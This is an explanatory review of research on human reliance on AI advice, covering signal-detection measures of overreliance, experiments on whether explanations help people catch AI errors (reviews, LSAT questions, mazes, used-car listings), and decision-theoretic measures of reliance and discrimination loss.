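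Like the earlier calculation with RSR and RAIR, the paper's formula for final accuracy counts the errors people correct by switching and the right answers they give up. It estimates how many there are by treating the errors of the person and the AI as independent:

final accuracy = human accuracy + (human error rate × AI accuracy × hit rate) − (human accuracy × AI error rate × false alarm rate)

The formula shows why more willingness to accept advice helps in some tasks and hurts in others. In the hotel-review dataset, people were right 51% of the time without help and the AI 87%. Someone with the average hit and false alarm rates of 34% and 20% would reach about 64% accuracy. If they moved their criterion from 0.63 to −0.63 without getting better at telling good advice from bad, these rates would rise to 80% and 66%, and their accuracy to about 81%. For a set of book reviews, where people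 were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, the same change would lower accuracy from about 89% to 87%.

Berger and colleagues wanted to know whether people should receive AI advice at all. In the alternative they propose, a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. The paper's abstract attributes the advantage to people's inability to discriminate well enough between right and wrong advice. The averages suggest that willingness to side with the AI matters at least as much. The tiebreakers agreed with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. They were hardly more discerning than people who received advice, but they sided with the AI far more often. They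 also let more of its errors through, so an overreliance rate alone would favour the less accurate procedure. (Averages across such different tasks are only a rough guide.)

The model correctly predicted which procedure would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons, including some in which the AI explained its advice. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the tiebreaking procedure won most of the comparisons, so always picking it would also have done well. The researchers also estimated d′ and c from the same data they used to test the predictions.

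In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without AI, so the researchers couldn't observe individuals changing their minds and instead inferred switching from the difference between the groups. If everyone in the group without AI already agreed with the AI on a case, the researchers set the acceptance rate for that case to zero, even though there was no disagreement to resolve. This could make people look more reluctant to take advice than they were.

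### A criterion for the decision itself

The measures d′ and c can also describe something other than acceptance of advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. A hit is correctly saying the theme is present, and a false alarm is saying so when it is absent. The criterion c therefore measures how much evidence people need before they say the theme is present, regardless of what the AI recommends.

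The analysis covers 290 people, each assigned to one of five conditions. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. These groups saw the recommendations alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternative interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Everyone did ten training trials with feedback and ten test trials without it.

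Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, and the condition had no significant overall effect on d′. However, the three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence than the group without AI to say that a theme was present. Their criterion was lower by 0.19 for recommendations alone, 0.34 for recommendations with explanations and 0.21 for recommendations with exploration. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

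Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias" because it changes which errors people make without changing how many. In a forensic investigation, the same change could mean more false accusations and fewer missed suspects. This shift does not show that people accepted more wrong advice. If an AI says "yes" more often than people do on their own, those who follow it will also say "yes" more often, and their criterion will fall. If the AI says "no" more often, following it will raise their criterion. Readers need to check what each paper counts as a hit before comparing values of c.

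The researchers also argue that expertise does not protect people, because knowledge of the task predicted higher sensitivity but not a different criterion. The participants were laypeople recruited online, so the result is weak evidence about forensic analysts.

### What the method assumes

The standard formulas for d′ assume that how convincing the advice seems varies as much for wrong advice as for right advice. This may not be true. If an AI's wrong answers range from absurd to very convincing while its right ones all look similar, a change in people's willingness to accept advice can alter the calculated d′ even when their ability to spot errors stays the same.

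The central assumption is that making people more or less willing to say yes changes the criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d′). *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this with language models, which judged whether texts were written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, but the change was statistically significant in 28 comparisons. The assumption therefore held approximately, at least for those models, but a small difference in d′ between two interfaces could still result from a change in willingness.

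A positive d′ also doesn't show that someone evaluated the advice. People may switch to the AI's answer whenever they feel unsure of their own. If they are more often wrong when unsure, they will switch to right advice more often than to wrong advice without examining it.

In a one-stage experiment, participants don't answer before seeing the AI's prediction, so researchers can only measure how often final answers agree with right and wrong predictions. These rates mix people's own knowledge with their judgement of the advice. Someone who ignores the AI but knows the subject will agree with most of its right predictions and few of its wrong ones. Calculated from these rates, d′ in the original constructed data is 1.47 instead of 0.90.

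In the meal experiment, people given explained advice accepted about 72% of right suggestions and 64% of wrong ones, compared with 67% and 48% under cognitive forcing. With that caution, these rates imply that forcing raised d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c from about −0.5 to −0.2. Forcing seems to have made people less willing to accept suggestions and also better at telling right ones from wrong ones in their final choices, perhaps because they used more of their own knowledge. These are rough calculations, and nobody has tested whether the difference in d′ is significant.

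### Too few trials per person

Signal detection measures need more data than most experiments collect from each participant. Suppose the AI is wrong six times and a participant first disagrees with it on four of those trials. If they never switch, their false alarm rate is zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. A common solution is to add half a false alarm and one trial:

corrected false alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5) ÷ (wrong-advice trials + 1)

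Researchers correct hit rates in the same way. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction makes the calculation possible but doesn't supply the missing information. For the participant with four disagreements, zero switches gives a corrected rate of 10% and one switch gives 30%. That single answer changes d′ by 0.76, most of the 0.90 in the constructed data.

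Combining everyone's trials avoids infinite values but introduces another error, because people have different criteria. If two people each have a d′ of 2, but one has a criterion of 1 and the other −1, their hit rates are 50% and 98%, and their false alarm rates are 2% and 50%. The average rates, 74% and 26%, give a d′ of only 1.28. A mixed-effects model that estimates sensitivity and criterion together, and lets both vary between people, reduces this problem.

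With few trials, people can also look better than the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who sees ten recommendations, seven of them right, and follows seven at random has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI. With 100 recommendations from an AI that is right 60% of the time, someone who follows 95 at random has a 31.4% chance, because a few lucky rejections are enough.

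## Whether explanations raise or lower the rate

Researchers have most often compared AI advice with an explanation to the same advice without one. An explanation might highlight the words that most influenced a prediction, show similar cases, or give a short argument for the answer. In many experiments, explanations have made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Designers hope instead that explanations will help people notice bad reasoning and reject the advice, which should lower the overreliance rate without a matching rise in the underreliance rate.

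### Reviews and law-school questions

Several early studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found a common flaw in them (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021). In every study they reviewed that gave comparable figures, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one, people with the AI's help correctly judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive 74.6% of the time, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Explanations could therefore have raised accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often.

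To avoid this, the researchers matched the AI's accuracy to people's. In two tasks, one with 50 beer reviews and the other with 50 book reviews, participants judged whether each review was mostly positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set, and people in a pilot study were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The third task had 20 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI got 65% of these right and people got 67%. The AI was therefore wrong on eight reviews in each set and on seven LSAT questions.

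About 100 people worked in each condition, and those with AI help saw the AI's answer straight away. In the baseline AI condition, they also saw its confidence as a percentage. The other AI conditions added one of three kinds of explanation. One supported only the AI's answer, for example by highlighting the words in a review that counted most towards it. Another also supported the second most likely answer. The third, which the researchers called adaptive, explained both answers when the AI's confidence was low and only the AI's answer otherwise.

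For the reviews, either software or one of the researchers chose the highlights. The researcher picked a short, convincing phrase for each side. No software could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher condensed the explanations in a preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option.

Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence classified 89% of the beer reviews correctly, and people who also saw highlights for that answer classified 88% correctly. Both groups achieved complementary performance, meaning they did better than the AI alone (84%) and people alone (82%), but the explanations did not contribute to this gain.

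This lack of an overall difference concealed two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people right more often when the AI was right and less often when it was wrong. The reviews had only two possible answers, so lower accuracy on wrong-AI trials means a higher overreliance rate. (The researchers tested overall accuracy for significance but gave these separate results only as averages with confidence intervals, so they are less certain.)

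When an AI is 84% accurate, overall accuracy can easily mask a large rise in overreliance, because the AI makes few errors. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept two more of every 100 correct predictions, which adds 0.84 × 2 = 1.7 points to their accuracy. To cancel that gain, they would have to accept more than ten more of every 100 wrong predictions (0.16 × 10.5 = 1.7).

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5%. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were fairly obvious. Participants also learned after each review whether they had answered correctly, and 30% of those sampled said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make clear mistakes and learned to rely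 on it less. But the baseline group saw the same mistakes and got the same feedback, so this doesn't explain why people with explanations did better. Perhaps the highlights made the mistakes even easier to notice.

Few people seem to have used the explanations as intended. In a sample of comments from participants who had seen them, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% said they used them to read the review faster. More participants rated adaptive highlights as useful when a researcher chose them than when software did, but accuracy was not significantly higher.

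The adaptive explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy, though they should have had a good chance of doing so. Seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of reviews fell in the 25-review half where it was least confident, and people agreed with the AI less in that half when they saw both sides. But the AI was right on the other 18 reviews in that half, so people still had to work out which predictions were wrong.

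### Weighing the effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues doubted that the way people think makes overreliance unavoidable. For example, people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss. The researchers argued that people decide, perhaps unconsciously, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. Someone can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer, or follow it without checking. Following it takes almost no effort, but the person will be wrong whenever the AI is.

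Their argument can be put roughly as a formula. Checking is worthwhile if:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking corrects the error × value of a right answer > effort of checking

In their experiment, people earned a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each right answer. The AI was wrong on four of 16 mazes, so someone who caught and corrected every error would have earned an average of a quarter of the bonus more per maze than someone who always followed the AI. That is a quarter of a cent at the low bonus and 12.5 cents at the high one. A large maze takes a while to solve, and few people would do it for a quarter of a cent. If the AI were right 98% of the time, checking would add only one cent per maze even at the high bonus.

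An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the AI's answer easier to check. It should make no difference if following it takes as much effort as solving the problem. The researchers believe this is why earlier experiments found no benefit. They think judging a meal from an AI's list of ingredients takes about as much effort as judging it from the picture, and that the logical arguments for the LSAT answers were too complicated to be useful. They suggest that the sentiment of a review may be so easy to judge that people don't need an explanation.

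This reasoning is a little too flexible. It attributes one null result to a task that was too easy and another to an explanation that was too hard, but nobody measured the effort in either case. It also doesn't explain why explanations would *raise* overreliance. If explanations only changed the effort of checking a prediction, people could ignore an unhelpful one and do no worse than without it. The results for beer reviews and LSAT questions suggest that explanations also persuade people to accept the AI's answer.

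### Five experiments with mazes

In the maze task, a simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. The task let the researchers vary the effort of solving a maze separately from the effort of checking an explanation. The easy mazes were 10 × 10 squares, the medium ones 25 × 25, and the hard ones 50 × 50. Participants who did easy and medium mazes saw six wrong predictions in 30, and those who did hard ones saw three in 15. The main type of explanation highlighted a route from the start to the AI's suggested exit.

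The table gives the results of the first four studies, including the main comparisons from the third. A positive number means people accepted fewer wrong predictions in the second condition than in the first.

| Study | Mazes | First condition | Second condition | Fall in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium, then easy | Prediction only | Prediction only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
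| 1 | Easy | Prediction only | Highlighted route | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Medium | Prediction only | Highlighted route | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Hard | Prediction only | Highlighted route | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Medium | Route in words | Highlighted route | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Hard | Route in words | Highlighted route | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 3 | Hard | Highlighted route | Route that stops at the wall | 1.48 | −0.49 to 3.60 |
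| 3 | Hard | Highlighted route | Route that turns blue after the wall | 39.82 | 3.84 to 152.03 |
| 4 | Hard | One-cent bonus | 50-cent bonus | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | Hard | Prediction only | Highlighted route | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

These numbers are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. They appear to be differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of accepted to rejected predictions. If so, a fall of 1.74 would take someone from accepting half of the AI's wrong predictions to accepting about 15%. The ends of the interval correspond to 29% and 6%, so the effect in hard mazes is large, but its size is uncertain.

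In the first study, highlighted routes clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes, but not in easy or medium ones. In an exploratory analysis, they also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes. Since the AI was right on four mazes out of five, this makes it unlikely that people had just become more reluctant to accept any prediction. The benefit of explanations in hard mazes did not seem to depend on need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking (interaction 0.35, interval −0.76 to 1.49).

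The second study replaced the highlighted line with a list of directions such as "left, up, right, up", which contains the same information but has to be traced through the maze step by step. People overrelied more with the written route than with the highlighted one, and about as much as with no explanation, so these explanations weren't persuasive in themselves.

In the third study, the researchers made the AI's mistakes as obvious as they could. If the AI's route crossed a wall, the line either stopped there or continued in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong prediction in any of their three wrong-AI trials. (The estimate of 39.82 is so large, and its interval so wide, because the log-odds of a zero rate are minus infinity.) Even if all 45 trials were independent, a true overreliance rate of about 6% could have produced the same result.

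The fourth study, which compared the two bonuses, also tested highlighted routes on new participants and again found that the highlighting reduced overreliance.

The fifth study measured how much people value an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The second amount went up or down depending on their choices until they were nearly indifferent between the two offers. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5.2 to 28.7), and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one (9.5 to 27.8). In a medium maze, 100 credits were worth ten cents, so the second difference was just under two cents. People evidently value explanations that save them effort, but this doesn't show that they use the time they save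 to look for errors. They might pay for an explanation because it makes an answer easier to accept.

### What the maze results support

The paper reports 731 participants across five studies. The listed sample sizes (340, 340, 286, 114 and 76) add up to 1,156 because the second and third studies reused data from earlier ones. The second study compared 170 new participants with 170 from the first, and the third compared 31 new participants with 255 from the first two. Counting each person once gives 340 + 170 + 31 + 114 + 76 = 731.

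This reuse weakens the second and third studies. All 170 new participants in the second study got written routes, while the people with highlighted routes had taken part in the first study. The researchers therefore did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of explanation, and a difference between the two rounds of recruitment could explain some of the result. The first two studies also share a highlighted-route group, so both would exaggerate the benefit of highlighting if that group happened to be unusually careful. The fourth study reduces this concern because it found the benefit again with new people in both conditions.

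The evidence that explanations help *more* in harder mazes is weaker than the evidence that they help in hard ones. The estimates for easy, medium and hard mazes (0.16, 0.92 and 1.74) rise in the order that Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted, but their intervals overlap considerably. Calculated roughly from the published intervals, the difference is 1.58 between hard and easy mazes (interval about −0.6 to 3.7) and 0.82 between hard and medium mazes (about −0.7 to 2.3). Both intervals include zero, so either difference could be due to chance.

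The interval for easy mazes is too wide to confirm the researchers' prediction that explanations make no difference there, though they also counted this result as confirmation. The interval includes an improvement larger than the one they found in hard mazes. There may also have been little overreliance to reduce in easy mazes. If the estimates are log-odds, someone who accepted half of the wrong predictions in medium mazes would have accepted only about 2% in easy ones, even without an explanation.

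Casolin and colleagues object more broadly that this research looked only at overreliance and did not compare people's decisions with those they would have made without AI. The higher accuracy in hard mazes partly answers the first criticism, but the second still applies because the main phase of the experiments had no group without AI.

### From mazes to medicine and law

A highlighted route is an unusually good explanation because it amounts to a proof. The exit is right if the line reaches it from the start without crossing a wall, and the AI has made a mistake if the line crosses one. Anyone can check this by following the line, without searching the rest of the maze or knowing how the AI found the route.

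Few explanations in medicine make an AI's mistakes easy to spot. Suppose an AI suggests that a patient has pneumonia and highlights part of an X-ray. The highlight shows which area influenced the prediction, but a doctor still has to decide whether that area shows pneumonia, which was the original question. If the AI has mistaken something harmless for disease, the highlight will be in the right place but won't reveal that the diagnosis is wrong.

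Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They note that the highlights in common image and text tasks give incomplete information about a model, and that methods that score each factor's importance don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right. Their own explanations were "perfect" because they always exposed the AI's errors. The blue line even marked the exact point where the AI had gone wrong, and a real system that could detect its own errors that reliably could correct them.

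Doctors may also lack the time to check. The paper cites a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This request is sensible on the effort-and-benefit account, because doctors can use validation results to estimate how often the tool will be wrong and decide how much checking is worthwhile. They still can't tell from those results which predictions are wrong.

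In legal work, some of what an AI writes is easy to check and some is not. A lawyer can check a citation, much as one can check a maze route, by looking up the case to see whether it exists and contains the quoted passage. The lawyers who filed a brief with six invented citations could have discovered the problem this way. But it is much harder to check whether a real precedent supports an argument, and an AI can write a fluent argument for the wrong conclusion. The LSAT experiment is more like this harder task than the mazes are, and its supporting arguments made people's answers worse when the AI was wrong.

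The appendix to the maze paper describes two studies the researchers had registered earlier, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs. The explanation highlighted the text that contained the AI's answer, which is closer to how many real products work. The researchers saw no large effect, stopped both studies early and did not report the results. They think the longer passages were still too easy because people could skim them for keywords, and some participants said they did this. That may be right, but the maze experiments still came after a more realistic task had failed to show the effect. They show that explanations can reduce overreliance, as the paper's title claims, but not that explanations usually do.

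### Used cars and other recent evidence

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested explanations on a more familiar judgement, whether the asking price in an online used-car listing was reasonable or too high. The 240 participants, in Germany and Austria, all had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but professional dealers could not take part. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs and technical details, along with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. The researchers selected the listings so that the model was right on 12 and wrong on four, according to three independent car experts. Half of the participants also saw a short written explanation of the advice.

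| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Final decisions that were right | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Explanations significantly increased acceptance of right advice (p = .007). People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference (p = .515). The published interval for this change runs from a fall in overreliance of about four points to a rise of about eight, so a small benefit remains possible. But the results show no sign that explanations helped people detect errors. The effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, hardly changed.

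The three-point rise in accuracy was significant in the planned one-sided test and borderline in a two-sided test. The rise is unimpressive, because people who always followed the model would have been right 75% of the time.

The explanations in this experiment were also less likely than most to reveal an error. To keep the conditions separate, the researchers told the model not to mention any conflict between the photographs and the technical details when it explained its overall advice. But a remark such as "the car looks well kept, but the mileage is high for this price" might prompt a buyer to reconsider. Explanations that include such remarks might work better, although the two-sided explanations for reviews and LSAT questions did not improve overall accuracy.

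Another form of transparency in the experiment did increase overreliance. Some participants saw three verdicts from the model: one based on the photographs, one on the technical details and an overall verdict based on both. They accepted wrong advice 64.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% for people who saw only the overall verdict (p = .040). The effect came from listings where the photograph and detail verdicts agreed, for which overreliance rose from 62.5% to 75%. When these verdicts disagreed, seeing them made no difference. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the other two agreed.

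Other comparisons mostly had similar results. In a study with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that explanations based on important features, examples, or both improved reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. Casolin and colleagues also describe the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced RSR and RAIR. In that experiment, feature-based explanations raised RAIR but made no significant difference to RSR, so people accepted more right advice without becoming better at resisting wrong advice. They also mention an exception, an image-classification study in which examples helped people identify wrong advice.

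The same explanation may also affect people differently. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion explained with text or a bar chart, and could then switch. Among people with previous AI experience, those who saw text switched from a right choice to a wrong suggestion 36.9% of the time, and from a wrong choice to a right suggestion 51.1% of the time. Experienced people who saw bar charts switched to a wrong suggestion more often, 59.0% of the time. Among people without AI experience, the rate of wrong switches with text was 73.3%. The researchers could not assign experience at random, so something else about these groups may explain the difference. Still, an average over all participants could hide that an explanation works tolerably well for some people and badly for others.

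### When an explanation helps

The maze and used-car experiments differ most in whether people can use the explanation to tell that the AI is wrong. A wrong route through the maze crosses a wall, which anyone who follows the line will see. A wrong verdict on a car comes with a sentence about mileage or paintwork that sounds much like the sentence for a right one, so it gives people another reason to believe the verdict.

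An explanation helps people detect an AI's errors if the errors are visible in it, checking it takes less effort than solving the problem, and people have a reason to check. A worked calculation or a quotation with a link to its source can meet these conditions, because the reader can compare it with something outside the AI. An explanation that only describes what influenced the model usually doesn't meet them.

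More accurate explanations of the model won't necessarily reduce overreliance. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between explanations that are plausible to readers, faithful to how the model reached its answer, and useful for the reader's purpose. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in a wrong answer, but a faithful one may not help either. If a model misjudges a car because it gives too much weight to mileage, a faithful explanation will mention the mileage, but a buyer who doesn't know how much mileage should matter still won't recognize the error.

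Before running a full experiment, designers can test whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors. They can show potential users a set of right and wrong predictions with the AI's explanations and ask which predictions are wrong. A second group should do the same without the explanations. If the first group does no better, the explanations are unlikely to help anyone catch errors, and any change they cause in the overreliance rate probably comes from making people more or less willing to accept advice in general. If the first group does better, the designers still need to find out whether people will make the effort to look for mistakes without being asked.

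## When accepting a wrong prediction was a reasonable decision

In the constructed experiment, people are right 68% of the time on their own and the AI is right 80% of the time. Suppose a participant cannot tell which of the AI's predictions are wrong. Her best strategy is to follow all of them, which makes her right 80% of the time. If she tossed a coin at every disagreement, she would average 74%. But following every prediction means accepting every wrong one, so her best strategy gives her an overreliance rate of 100%, the worst possible score.

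The main objection to the standard definition of overreliance is that researchers who use it judge a decision by how it turned out, even if the person could not have known better at the time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this "outcome-graded" reliance and give the example of two identical loan applications for which the AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and overreliance in the other, although no loan officer could have told them apart. They also imagine someone who is right 60% of the time and has the help of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer, she should obviously follow the AI, but when it is wrong, her decision counts as overreliance.

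Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, in which people should accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. What is reasonable then depends on what they know. Someone who knows only the two track records should always side with the more accurate party, and so can never do better than that party alone. Someone who also knows when the AI is more or less reliable can do better. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept all its alarms and concentrate on the cases it clears.

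The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on chance, so nobody can recognise every wrong prediction in advance. In the maze and meal experiments, the evidence was on the screen, so a participant who made the effort to check could have recognised that a prediction was wrong.

### A rational decision-maker as the yardstick

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman give researchers a way to calculate a reasonable strategy. They argue that the standard definition of overreliance leads to contradictory diagnoses. If people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they would have gained by following the AI more often, which suggests underreliance. But researchers who applied the standard definition to such results found that most of the loss came from accepting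 wrong predictions, so they diagnosed overreliance.

Guo and colleagues also object that the standard definition treats every accepted error alike, whether the person's own answer was about as likely to be right as the AI's or far more likely. Accepting the AI's answer is clearly a worse mistake in the second case.

Their method treats the person as if she had two jobs. She first gives an answer of her own, as one of two advisers, and then chooses between that answer and the AI's. The calculation starts with four quantities:

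1. The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's. It equals the switch rate, so trials on which the person and the AI agree don't count.
2. The **rational baseline** is the score she would get by always following whichever of the two is more accurate overall.
3. The **rational benchmark** is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff.
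4. The **appropriate reliance level** is how often this ideal decision-maker follows the AI in disagreements.

By this definition, a person overrelies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and underrelies if it is lower. Overreliance is therefore a feature of a series of decisions, and accepting one wrong prediction is never enough to establish it.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) contains a simple model of why there is a best level of reliance on AI. Workers follow the AI whenever their own chance of being right falls below a cutoff. As they raise the cutoff, accuracy rises until the cutoff equals the AI's accuracy, then falls because they are giving up answers that were more likely to be right than the AI's.

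Knowing that someone is above or below the best level doesn't show how much it matters. If the person and the AI are both guessing, for example, every reliance level gives the same expected score. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the damage in lost payoff. They calculate a further score, which can be called the constrained benchmark: the best that an ideal decision-maker could do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. This splits the shortfall into two parts:

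reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Both are measured as shares of the most that a person and an AI working together could gain over the better of the two alone. If the losses add up to less than 100%, the pair has achieved complementary performance.

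### The losses in the constructed data

If each right answer is worth one point, the baseline is the AI's own score of 800. An ideal decision-maker who chose the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would score 920, because both are wrong on the other 80 trials. The possible gain over the baseline is 120 points.

People disagree with the AI on 410 trials. The AI is right on 240 of these, the person is right on 120, and both are wrong on the remaining 50. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the 240, rejects it on the 120, and can do either on the 50. Any reliance level from 240 ÷ 410 = 58.5% to 290 ÷ 410 = 70.7% is therefore optimal.

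In the original condition, people follow the AI in 228 disagreements, or 55.6%. They underrely slightly, even though they accept 45% of its wrong predictions. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 228 times would use all of them on cases where it was right. She would miss 12 of the 240 and score 908. The participants scored 818:

reliance loss = (920 − 908) ÷ 120 = 10%

discrimination loss = (908 − 818) ÷ 120 = 75%

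The table adds the groups that saw a warning or explanations. (Guo and colleagues calculate the constrained benchmark separately for each participant. Pooling everyone's trials, as here, keeps the arithmetic short.)

| | Warning | Original | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which people follow the AI | 147 (35.9%) | 228 (55.6%) | 298 (72.7%) |
| Constrained benchmark | 827 | 908 | 912 |
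| Actual score | 785 | 818 | 830 |
| Reliance loss | 77.5% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Discrimination loss | 35% | 75% | 68.3% |
| Overreliance rate | 30% | 45% | 62% |

People who saw explanations followed the AI eight times more than the top of the optimal range, so they overrelied on it, but they lost only eight points as a result. With the warning, the two losses add up to more than 100%, so people would have done better to follow the AI blindly.

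Discrimination loss depends on how often people follow the AI as well as on how well they tell right advice from wrong. All three groups have the same sensitivity (d′ = 0.90), yet their discrimination losses range from 35% to 75%. Someone who always or never follows the AI has a discrimination loss of zero, because she doesn't choose between cases. The loss tends to be larger at middling reliance levels, where it matters most which cases people pick. A researcher who saw it fall from 75% to 35% might conclude that the warning had improved people's judgement, when it had only made them follow the AI less. The measure is safest for comparing conditions with similar reliance levels.

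### How much the ideal decision-maker knows

The benchmark of 920 assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the right answer on every trial, so it brings back the hindsight that the method was supposed to remove. A fairer benchmark would give the decision-maker only the information that the participants had.

Suppose that the only useful clue is how confident people are in their first answers, and that the 410 disagreements divide like this:

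| | Person right | AI right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person confident | 90 | 40 | 20 | 150 |
| Person unsure | 30 | 200 | 30 | 260 |

The best policy is to keep confident answers and follow the AI when unsure. Including the 560 trials where both are right, this policy scores 560 + 90 + 200 = 850. The person accepts 60 wrong predictions when unsure, plus the 30 that match their own first answer, so the overreliance rate is 90 ÷ 200, or 45%.

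The original participants also had an overreliance rate of 45%, but they scored only 818. They lost the other 32 points entirely by rejecting correct predictions. The same overreliance rate can therefore result from the best possible use of the evidence or from a considerably worse one.

The two losses change as well. The possible gain is now only 50 points, from 800 to 850. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 228 times would score about 829, so the original participants have a reliance loss of 42% and a discrimination loss of 22%. Their main problem is now following the AI too rarely, whereas with the full-knowledge benchmark it was following the AI in the wrong cases. A designer would therefore draw opposite lessons from the same decisions, depending on the benchmark.

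With even less information, the method stops working. If the ideal decision-maker knew only that the two answers differed, she would always follow the AI, which is right in twice as many disagreements as the person. Her score would be 800, the same as the baseline, so calculating either loss would require dividing by zero.

### The law-school questions again

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. The best known is by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations seemed to increase overreliance. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed only the law-school questions from that experiment.

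In every condition, people followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, so they overrelied under the new definition too. The constrained benchmark was very close to the full one, so this excess reliance caused little loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The losses appear in charts, without exact percentages. People did better than the baseline, as Bansal and colleagues had found, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

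If this is right, making people more sceptical of the AI in general would have achieved little. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should instead help people tell when the AI is likely to succeed.

The reanalysis warrants caution because participants in this experiment saw the AI's answer straight away and never gave their own answer first. It has to model the answer each participant would have given without the AI as a draw from the answers people tend to give to that question, and it can't identify which participants would have disagreed with the AI.

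The main analysis also comes close to giving the ideal decision-maker the correct answers, because each question has a fixed answer. In the constructed data, such a benchmark made discrimination loss look like the main problem when it may not have been. Guo and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with a less well-informed benchmark, and discrimination loss was again by far the larger of the two losses. This makes the result more credible, although even the weaker benchmark may use patterns that participants had no chance to learn.

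In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much more accurate than they were. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from people's own answers. This made the experiment badly suited to testing for complementary performance, and a researcher could have found that out before comparing any interfaces. Reliance loss was similar whether people were told the AI's accuracy or shown a heatmap of important words, but discrimination loss was lower when they were told the accuracy.

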